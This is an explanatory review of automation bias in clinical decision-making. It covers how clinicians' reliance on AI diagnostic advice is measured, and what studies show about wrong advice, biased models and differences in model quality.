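# Automation bias and clinicians' reliance on AI diagnostic advice: the effects of visibility and model quality

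## What automation bias is and how reliance on AI advice is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. In medicine, the output usually comes from clinical decision support, which is software that reads a scan or heart tracing, proposes a diagnosis, or warns about a prescription, while a clinician makes the final decision. Clinicians tend to make better decisions with this software, but some of its advice is wrong, and they sometimes follow it into mistakes they would not have made alone. They also sometimes reject good advice. Both habits affect how much patients benefit from an AI system, but measures of the system's own accuracy don't capture them.

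Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate screening mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image, the radiologists saw a category suggested by an AI system, and the suggestion was deliberately wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), the share of correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. We can't tell from this figure how any single wrong rating came about, because a radiologist who correctly recognised a benign breast and then deferred to the suggestion would get the same score as one who misread the image before looking at the suggestion.

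### Commission, omission and complacency

Wrong advice can lead to commission errors, in which a clinician acts on the advice, and omission errors, in which a clinician misses a finding because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) counted a commission error when a prescriber dropped a safe drug because of a false alert, and an omission error when a prescriber let a harmful prescription through after the software raised no alert.

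The distinction between omission and commission errors is less clear in diagnosis, because many AI systems give a result for every patient, and "no disease" is both advice and a failure to flag. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), classes following a false all-clear as an omission error. Under that convention, omission errors lower a clinician's sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom she correctly identifies), and commission errors lower her specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom she correctly clears).

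Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or discounting it when it is right. A clinician who follows right advice and rejects wrong advice shows appropriate reliance. These terms describe behaviour only. Automation bias is one explanation of over-reliance, but there are others, such as lacking the knowledge to spot the mistake. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley, writing about automation in general, called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse".

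Complacency is related to automation bias, and writers often conflate the two. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) roughly distinguishes a clinician with automation bias, who accepts the system's guidance and stops looking for confirming evidence, from a complacent clinician, who misses errors because the system has usually been reliable, she is handling several tasks at once and her shift is nearly over. Alberdi (2009) doubts that complacency explains as much as people suppose. Errors that look like carelessness may come from complex reasoning under uncertainty, which varies with the case, the operator's skill and the tool's design.

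### From the cockpit to the clinic

The research began in aviation. In *Automation bias*, a study first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in computerised cockpits, with opportunities for both kinds of error. They defined the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

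People also miss things without automation, so an experiment described in Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, included a group without it. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations an average of 3.92 times, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

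Although the aid led to new errors, the students who had it did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so too much trust in it is a poor explanation of their mistakes.

Medical researchers took up the question later. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) is a systematic review with a focus on healthcare, and Goddard's thesis gives the details. She pooled four studies, three on electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and one on drug orders. Participants erred in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with erroneous computer support and in 172 of 407 cases (42%) without it. The pooled estimate was a 26% higher risk of a wrong decision (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Goddard calculated this figure, though later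 authors sometimes credit it to *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017).

Lyell and Coiera's review found that automation bias also occurs when people do a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which the advice is hard to check. Human factors researchers had mostly held that it arises when people do several tasks at once. The finding matters for radiologists and pathologists, who often have one image and no independent instrument to check the advice against.

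### Crossing the first judgement with the advice

The clearest way to sort these errors is to record the clinician's diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the advice itself. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the two can combine in four ways.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First judgement right** | They agree. The clinician normally stays right. | They disagree. If she keeps her judgement, she relies appropriately. If she switches, the case is a negative consultation. |
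| **First judgement wrong** | They disagree. If she switches, the case is a positive consultation. If she keeps her judgement, she under-relies. | They agree on the wrong answer, and the advice gives her no reason to look again. |

In a negative consultation, a clinician changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after seeing the advice. A positive consultation is the reverse. When there are more than two possible diagnoses, a clinician can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which counts as neither.

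A hypothetical example shows how the measures are related. A clinician judges 100 patients, 40 with a disease and 60 without. Alone, she correctly identifies the disease in 30 of the 40 (75% sensitivity) and correctly rules it out in 51 of the 60 (85% specificity), so her accuracy is 81%. The AI identifies it in 36 of the 40 (90% sensitivity) and rules it out in 48 of the 60 (80% specificity), for an accuracy of 84%. She then sees the AI's advice and may change her diagnoses.

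| First judgement and advice | With disease | Without disease | All | Verdicts she changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 27 | 42 | 69 | 0 |
| Judgement right, advice wrong | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 (1 with disease, 5 without) |
| Judgement wrong, advice right | 9 | 6 | 15 | 8 (6 with disease, 2 without) |
| Both wrong | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Among patients with the disease, she gains six correct verdicts and loses one, so she is right in 35 of 40, a sensitivity of 87.5%. Among patients without it, she gains two and loses five, so she is right in 48 of 60, a specificity of 80%. Her accuracy rises two points to 83% because eight consultations are positive and six are negative. The accuracy figure does not show that her sensitivity rises while her specificity falls, a pattern that Goddard found in four studies of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on images. If she had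 always known when to trust the advice, she would have been right in 96 cases, all except the four in which both she and the advice were wrong.

The rate of negative consultations depends heavily on the denominator the researcher chooses. Six negative consultations are 6% of all 100 cases, 37.5% of the 16 cases with wrong advice, and 50% of the 12 cases in which her initial judgement was correct and the advice was wrong.

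Published rates mostly use the first denominator, which makes them look small. In the four studies that Goddard lists, negative consultations made up 6% to 11% of cases. Friedman and colleagues, for example, tested two diagnostic programs in 1999 and found positive consultations in 12% of cases and negative ones in 6%. These figures are hard to compare because a system that is rarely wrong offers few chances for a negative consultation, and Goddard found that studies rarely stated how reliable their systems were.

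Goddard's own experiment fixed the reliability of the advice at 70%. Twenty-six general practitioners each chose prescriptions for 20 written scenarios, first alone and then with the computer's advice. Over the 520 cases, their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2%, or about 27 cases. That rate gives little indication of how often doctors gave up a correct answer when wrong advice contradicted it, because it is a share of all cases. If all of these switches followed wrong advice, they occurred in 17% of the 156 cases in which the advice was wrong. The doctors were initially right only about half the time, so they probably gave up about a third of the correct answers that wrong advice contradicted.

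Roy and colleagues use the strictest denominator, counting a commission error only when the first answer was correct and the new claim was false. They tested AI agents, but the same measure applies to clinicians.

Not every judgement is a yes or a no. Pathologists estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and here reliance comes in degrees. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

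weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI in which the mean was about 0.54. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. It also does not account for the quality of the advice, so a high value may reflect either over-reliance or good sense.

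### How researchers set up the comparison

Most of the evidence on diagnosis comes from reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases, usually with and without AI, and researchers score them against a reference diagnosis. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 88 of them on diagnostic interpretation. Of the diagnostic studies, 67 compared clinicians with and without AI, and 36 of those also reported how the AI performed alone. Accuracy was the most common primary outcome (39 of the 73 studies where one was measurable). In the worked example, accuracy alone would show that the clinician improved by two points but not that she lost six correct verdicts.

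To count consultations, a researcher needs two judgements on the same case from the same person. One way is to collect both in a single sitting, as Goddard did, with the doctor answering before and after seeing the advice. Any change then comes directly after the advice. This method is somewhat unrealistic, because a doctor who has just given an answer may defend it, and in many hospitals the AI's output is on the screen before she has formed any view.

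In a crossover design, the same clinicians read the cases under both conditions, with a wash-out period between readings so that they forget the cases. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cell percentages in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold for DNA sequencing, and found negative consultations in about 7% of the aided readings. Some of these may be unrelated to the AI, because such estimates vary a great deal between observers, and a pathologist who looks at the same image two weeks later may well cross the 25% line unprompted. The design did not include a second unaided reading, which would have shown how often this happens. The unaided reading also always came first, so the effects of practice and AI support cannot be separated.

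Researchers can avoid repeat readings by randomly assigning clinicians or patients to arms with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. In the analysis of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading. This is much stronger evidence about benefit in real screening than any laboratory study can offer. But each woman's images went through only one procedure, so the comparison can show the net effect of AI support but not how often the AI led a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion.

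Written vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented or adapted patients, give researchers the most control because they decide when the advice is wrong. Lyell and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students nine different prescribing scenarios, each with one genuine error planted in it. Each student worked through three scenarios with correct software alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three without support, and the researchers allocated the scenarios to these conditions at random. The study differed from practice in that the participants were students, no patient was at risk, and wrong advice was far more frequent than it would be in a working hospital. A vignette study can therefore establish that wrong advice causes errors, but it is a poor guide to how many errors wrong advice causes on a ward in a year.

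### Why agreement with wrong advice is not enough

In the worked example, the clinician ends up agreeing with wrong advice in ten of the 16 cases where the AI erred. In six of the ten, she switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. In the other four, she had made the same mistake before she saw any advice, so reporting that she over-relied on the AI 62.5% of the time would overstate its influence. A researcher who records only the final verdict cannot separate the two groups, which is why Goddard calls negative consultations, like these six, the clearest measure of automation bias.

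If a study did not record clinicians' first judgements, a group working without advice can serve as the comparison. Tsai and colleagues asked 30 physicians to interpret ECGs with or without a computer's reading. When that reading was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong interpretation in 93 of 180 cases, compared with 78 of 180 for physicians who had not seen it. The wrong reading therefore accounts for only the 15 extra cases, or about 8 percentage points, rather than the full 52%. In Goddard's analysis, the confidence interval for this study alone includes no effect. The rate of matching errors without advice was even higher in Hillson and colleagues' ECG experiment, where 40 of 57 interpretations matched the computer's error when participants did not see its report, compared with 55 of 63 when they did. The tracings were difficult, and the computer and the doctors tended to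 misread the same ones.

The effect can still be substantial after this correction. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students missed the planted error in 49.1% of scenarios without support and in 77.8% with incorrect support, a difference of 28.7 percentage points. Part of that difference may be due to distraction rather than trust in the absence of an alert, since the incorrect support also raised a false alert about a safe drug, which could have drawn the students' attention away from the dangerous one.

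In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% is the difference between readings made with right suggestions and readings made with wrong ones, so it combines the help from the right suggestions with the harm from the wrong ones. The drop is so large that harm probably accounts for much of it, but the share can't be measured without an unaided reading of the same images. Only a handful of the earlier studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

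An unaided baseline can show that the advice changed a clinician's decision, but not whether she was careless to follow it. In the worked example, the clinician and the AI disagree in 27 cases, and the AI is right in 15 of them. A clinician who knew only this would do slightly better by siding with the AI every time, even though she would change a right answer to a wrong one in the other 12 cases (negative consultations). Automation bias in the strict sense means that the advice took the place of checking, and the direct evidence for it is a record of whether the clinician checked. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, examined such records and linked less use of drug references to more prescribing errors. Even these records are incomplete evidence, because some people in earlier experiments looked at all the information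 they needed and still followed the wrong advice, which researchers call looking but not seeing.

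## What clinicians do when the AI's advice is wrong

Good diagnostic systems are rarely wrong, so a researcher who waits for their mistakes will collect only a handful. Most experimenters therefore insert wrong advice themselves, and some invent the whole AI system, so that they can decide how often it errs. In these experiments, clinicians often end up wrong in half or more of the cases with wrong advice. In a 2026 trial with a real model, however, pathologists replaced a correct diagnosis with the model's wrong one in only about 0.2% of readings. Both figures can be accurate because the first is a share of cases with wrong advice and the second is a share of all readings. The experimenters' choice of error rate accounts for much of the gap.

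### Planted errors in medical images

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reports the steepest falls in accuracy. In the experiment, 27 radiologists saw suggestions attributed to an invented AI system. They first rated ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system, and then rated 40 test mammograms, 12 of which had wrong suggestions. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the sizes of the three experience groups. The most senior radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice.

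| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically when the AI's suggestions were right, but when the suggestions were wrong, the most senior radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital that reviewed only the cases in which its AI was right would therefore learn little about which radiologists could catch a mistake. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average score on the study's measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the middle group and 1.2 for the most senior. Rating a healthy breast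 as suspicious is a commission error, and it can lead to unnecessary tests.

These figures are a poor guide to what happens in a clinic. Sánchez points out that the invented system erred far more often than systems in clinical use do, and that no patient depended on the readings. The scoring was also strict, because a radiologist who was off by one BI-RADS grade counted as wrong, just like one who rated a cancer as benign.

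A smaller experiment that Sánchez reviews examined omission errors and, unlike the study by Dratsch and colleagues, included unaided readings. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while an eye tracker followed their gaze. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This comparison is more informative than the mammography table because the same people read the same images both ways. But there were only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with cases that the AI got wrong.

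Wrong advice from a colleague may do similar damage. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Two of the eight diagnoses were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from a deep-learning model called CHEST-AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. They described both as performing as well as experts.

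Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and the other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but this had no detectable effect on their diagnoses.

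Individuals varied widely around these averages. Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times and 28% accepted it both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected it both times and 42% accepted it both times. Because everyone saw exactly two wrong diagnoses, these shares imply that radiologists rejected about 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience and attitudes to AI, significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

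Wrong advice was particularly harmful when the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers are known to overlook things. It gave physicians a plausible reason to stop looking before they had checked these difficult areas.

Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of wrong advice as a correct diagnosis, whatever the physician proposed instead, so true accuracy on those cases was probably lower than reported. The study also had no comparison without advice, so some physicians who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it on their own.

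In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) first asked 259 Swedish general practitioners, trainees and medical students to classify 21 photographs of eardrums without AI advice. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind it. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis on three of them. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on those three photographs it fell from 41% to 25%.

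The participants made 777 judgements on the three photographs. Their first answer was wrong in 455 of them and right in the other 322. In 174 of those 322 (54%), they changed to a wrong answer, which is called a negative consultation. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they changed to the right answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). They followed contradictory advice about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, which suggests that they could hardly tell the difference.

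These three photographs may have been an unusually hard test of participants' ability to resist wrong advice. Participants had been less accurate and less confident about them from the start, so they had weaker grounds for resisting. Some of the changes to wrong answers probably had nothing to do with the AI, since participants also changed to a wrong answer 9% of the time (284 of 3,132 cases) when their first answer was right and the AI agreed with it.

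When the AI gave wrong suggestions on the three photographs, the accuracy of the most experienced doctors, those with 11 or more years of practice, fell from 56% to 36%. This drop was at least as large in percentage points as any other group's, which is hard to square with Hedman and colleagues' conclusion that these doctors were not misled. Their conclusion rests on an index of automation bias that seems to divide the number of right answers abandoned by the number kept, since 174 divided by 148 gives the reported overall value of 1.2. The researchers treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI misled people, and the experienced doctors scored 0.9. By that formula, however, a score of 0.9 means that they abandoned about 47% of their right answers.

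### Wrong advice from language models

An image system usually gives a grade, a probability or a mark on the scan, while a language model can write out a diagnosis with reasons. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations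 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

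These averages appear to cover all six cases, but the advice had errors in only three. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the adjusted loss on the cases with errors averaged about 28 points. The loss may have been greater among physicians who read the flawed advice, because consulting it was voluntary and some may have skipped it.

Wrong advice still misled physicians in the trial after 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped because, as Sánchez notes, it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without a language model. Physicians who saw unaltered recommendations got good advice on all six cases, which accounts for part of the difference between the groups' scores. We therefore don't know how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone.

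*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), a simulation study of a voice-based assistant, deals with this problem better. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, a commercial assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses as it went along. In the other 120, the same assistant ran in the background with its output hidden from the physician.

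The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations (38%). The researchers planted no errors, but they had deliberately chosen difficult cases. They measured over-reliance by how often the physician's first-listed diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. It matched in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden.

As in the ECG experiments, most of this agreement occurs even when the physician does not see the advice. In this experiment, that may be partly because the assistant had only the information the physician drew out of the patient, so a physician who pursued the wrong idea could cause the assistant's advice to be wrong too. After adjustment, showing the advice increased agreement by an estimated 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). An effect of that size would matter in practice, but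 the experiment was too small to rule out no effect.

The physicians still did better with the assistant overall. They could list up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in an adjusted 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the physicians without it could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

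### Why the rates of harm differ so much

The 0.2% figure comes from a trial of PulmoFoundation, an AI model that interprets slides of lung tissue. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases both with and without the model, with a four-week break between rounds. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue and working out where a tumour had started. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it.

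Among the 5,264 readings with AI, the researchers found only 12 in which a pathologist who had been right without the model adopted its wrong answer. In 473 readings, about 39 times as many, the model was right and the pathologist moved from a wrong diagnosis to the correct one.

In the same trial, the model was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its mistake in 93 of them (77.5%). Although that rate looks as alarming as any from the planted-error experiments, the pathologists had also been wrong without AI in 81 of the 93. They had been right without AI in only 34 of the 120 readings, and in 12 of those 34 (35%) their final diagnosis matched the model's mistake.

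The rate of harm across all readings is the product of three quantities:

harm rate = share of advice that is wrong × share of those cases the clinician gets right alone × share of those right answers that she loses

The eardrum and lung experiments both recorded enough to calculate each part.

| | Eardrum photographs | Lung tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Readings with wrong advice | 777 of 5,439 (14.3%) | 120 of 5,264 (2.3%) |
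| Of these, right without AI | 322 (41.4%) | 34 (28.3%) |
| Of these, wrong with AI | 174 (54.0%) | 12 (35.3%) |
| Harm as a share of all readings | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The harm rate in the eardrum study was 14 times the rate in the lung trial. Wrong advice was about 6.3 times as common in the eardrum study because the researchers chose how often the invented AI would err. The other two quantities were each about 1.5 times as high. If the invented AI had erred as rarely as the lung model and the participants had behaved the same way, the harm rate would have been about 0.5%.

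The same arithmetic applies to the mammography experiment. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the 40 test mammograms, and the inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 62% of the time. If only 2.3% of the suggestions had been wrong, and the radiologists had responded to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment, they would have been correct about 78% of the time. This estimate is rough, because people who rarely see an error may check less carefully and miss more of the errors.

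Case mix affects the second quantity. Real models tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. The pathologists were right without AI in 83% of all readings but in only 28% of those where the model was wrong, so there were few correct answers that the wrong advice could change. An experimenter who plants errors can put them in easy cases, where most clinicians would have been right without AI, so the wrong advice can mislead many more of them.

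How much the AI can help also depends on the case mix. On the hardest third of the lung cases, accuracy rose from 60% to 80% with the model, while on the easiest third it stayed at 99%. In the voice simulation, physicians did about eight points worse with the assistant on the easiest quarter of cases. This drop is weak evidence of harm, because Cusacovich and colleagues classed a case as easy if physicians had done well on it without AI, and some of those good results will have been luck. Physicians would tend to do worse on those cases in any other set of consultations, even if the assistant had no effect.

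The 35% from the lung trial is also less certain than the trial's size suggests. All eight pathologists read every case, so the 120 readings with wrong advice come from only 15 cases. A simple confidence interval for 12 out of 34 runs from roughly 20% to 50%, and the real uncertainty is greater because several of those readings are of the same slides. Half of the pathologists also did the round with AI first, so they had no earlier answer to abandon. In another 20 readings, a pathologist was right without AI but wrong with it, even though the model was right. Over-reliance can't explain those errors, which probably reflect the normal variation between two readings of the same slide.

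A hospital deciding whether to use a system needs the harm rate across all readings, preferably from patients like its own, and the number of diagnoses that the system corrects. The share of right answers that clinicians lose is the relevant figure for judging how well they resist a wrong suggestion. The 77.5% figure is of little use for either purpose.

### Whether a human adviser would do the same harm

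Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial by Qazi and colleagues shows the ordinary effect of misinformation, which a human source would also produce. People usually do worse when a source they have reason to trust, such as a textbook, gives them false information instead of true information. The trial can't settle whether the objection is right, because everyone in it had access to advice from the same language model and the groups differed only in whether that advice contained planted errors.

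Testing the objection requires keeping the advice the same and changing its labelled source, as Gaube and colleagues did. Their result favours the objection. Physicians did much worse with wrong advice under both labels, and the label made no significant difference. Sánchez similarly concludes from the experiment that this kind of over-reliance reflects how clinicians take advice under uncertainty and is not specific to machines.

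But the result does not show that the two sources are equally misleading. The published regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct diagnosis differed between the labels by a factor of about 1.4 in both groups of physicians. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.2 for the radiologists and from about 1.0 to 1.9 for the others, so the data are compatible with either no difference or a fairly large one. The experiment also used short written findings about X-rays, and physicians may respond differently to a language model's lengthy argument for a diagnosis.

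The objection also depends on the definition of automation bias. If it means deferring to machines more than to other people, the trial by Qazi and colleagues provides no evidence of it, and Gaube and colleagues found none. This report uses the term to mean deferring instead of checking. In that sense, people who defer to a machine without checking its advice show automation bias even if they would do the same with a human adviser. The trial does not establish this kind of bias either, because we cannot tell from lower scores whether physicians checked the advice. It does establish that physicians with AI training reason worse when a language model's advice contains errors than when it does not.

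An AI system and a colleague may do different amounts of harm over a year, even if they are equally persuasive on any single case. Gaube and colleagues observe that physicians typically ask a colleague after reviewing the case themselves, whereas an AI system can present its diagnosis before they have formed a view. Physicians also ask for a second opinion on only some patients, while software can give one on all of them. The total harm depends on how often clinicians receive wrong advice and how readily they accept it. An experiment that shows everyone the same eight X-rays measures only how readily they accept it.

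## Clinicians given models of different quality

In studies that compared better and worse advice, poor models made clinicians less accurate and good models usually made them more accurate. Clinicians' decisions should improve with the model, because a model that errs less often gives them fewer wrong suggestions to follow. According to one claim, however, when clinicians can see a model's output while deciding, their accuracy, sensitivity and specificity can all be higher with a medium-quality model than with a high-quality one. No known primary study reports this result, so the task, sample and margin of error behind it are unknown.

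### What a test of the claim would need

Model quality is how often the model alone is right on the cases in question. A direct test would assign each clinician a medium-quality or high-quality model, then show the output to some clinicians in each group and hide it from the rest. Hidden output can't affect a diagnosis, so the clinicians who don't see it show how well each group would have done without help.

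Suppose that clinicians reach 84% accuracy when they can see a medium-quality model's output and 82% when they can see a high-quality model's output. If the matching groups with hidden output reach 80% and 76%, seeing the output raised accuracy by four points with the medium-quality model and six with the high-quality one. The medium-quality group had the higher final accuracy only because its baseline was four points higher.

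The claim names three measures, but one of them follows from the other two:

accuracy = share of patients with the disease × sensitivity + share without it × specificity

If two groups read the same cases, the group with higher sensitivity and higher specificity must also have higher accuracy. Raising both is still hard, because a clinician who simply becomes more willing to call scans abnormal will gain sensitivity but lose specificity.

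*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) comes closest to this design. It varied whether clinicians saw an AI system's predictions. In one condition, the system withheld its output on a set of cases where it was inaccurate. On the remaining cases, where the model was right 91% of the time, clinicians chose the correct treatment 76% of the time without AI, 81% with the ordinary system and 83% with the selective one. Both systems showed the same predictions on these cases, so the two-point difference is either noise or a side effect of withholding the other predictions. The reported intervals, 69% to 89% and 71% to 90%, are far too wide to tell which. The study also used only one model and divided its cases into accurate and inaccurate ones, so it can't show what happens when a hospital replaces a medium-quality model with a better one.

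### A standard model and a biased one

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured how much a bad model harms clinicians' diagnoses in a randomised study of 457 clinicians, published in *JAMA*. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from more than a dozen American states, as Miliard reports in *JAMA research*. They diagnosed hospital patients from written vignettes. Each clinician saw three predictions from a standard model, which the researchers had trained to be reasonably accurate, and three from a systematically biased one. One of the biased models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an explanation with each prediction, a heat map highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

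The University of Michigan press release *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports the gains with the standard model, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the results with the biased model.

| Advice | Clinicians' accuracy | Change from baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% | +4.4 |
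| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. Much of this difference arises because clinicians were already right 73% of the time, so good advice could add at most 27 points, while bad advice could take away up to 73. The standard model produced about 11% of the possible gain, and the biased model about 15% of the possible loss. By this measure, clinicians were only a little more responsive to bad advice than to good. Both percentages are net of any answers that changed in the opposite direction.

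We can also use these results to estimate the share of patients for whom a model could be biased before its benefit is cancelled. Suppose a model acts like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. If clinicians respond as they did in the vignettes, the gain disappears once the second group reaches about 20% of patients, since 2.9 × 0.8 roughly equals 11.3 × 0.2. A model that fails only in the very old could stay below this threshold and still mislead clinicians badly about those patients, and the hospital would see little sign of the problem in the model's average accuracy.

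When the model was biased, clinicians who saw explanations were only 2.2 points more accurate than those who did not, and the difference was not statistically significant. This was so even though some of the bias was visible in the explanations. One model's heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae because the researchers had trained it to predict the patient's age, and a clinician who studied the map could have noticed that these bones have little to do with pneumonia. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against flawed AI.

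This is good evidence that a bad model can leave clinicians worse off than no model. It has less bearing on the medium-quality claim, because the experiment did not include two acceptable models of different quality.

### Comparisons between better and worse models

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, compared two levels of AI quality, with the output visible in both. Thirty readers (20 chest radiologists and ten residents) first assessed 120 chest X-rays without AI. Half of the X-rays came from patients with lung cancer. In a second session, the readers assessed the same images with either a high-accuracy or a low-accuracy AI, without knowing there were two, according to Imaging Technology News (2023).

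The high-accuracy AI improved readers' detection of cancer more than the low-accuracy AI did. Readers using the high-accuracy AI also changed their answers more often, which the researchers call susceptibility. Readers should change their answers more often when the advice is better, so susceptibility in this sense is not necessarily a weakness. Everyone read without AI first, so practice may have contributed to the improvement in both groups, but it does not explain the difference between them well. One author works for Lunit, a company that sells medical imaging AI.

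The labels "high" and "low" are relative, so a low-accuracy model in one study could be medium-quality in another. Lee and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against a general rule that better models produce worse decisions, but it does not rule out a reversal at another pair of accuracy levels. Quality also depends on the task, and Chang Min Park, who led the study, told RSNA that hospitals need to consider the clinical setting as well as a model's performance.

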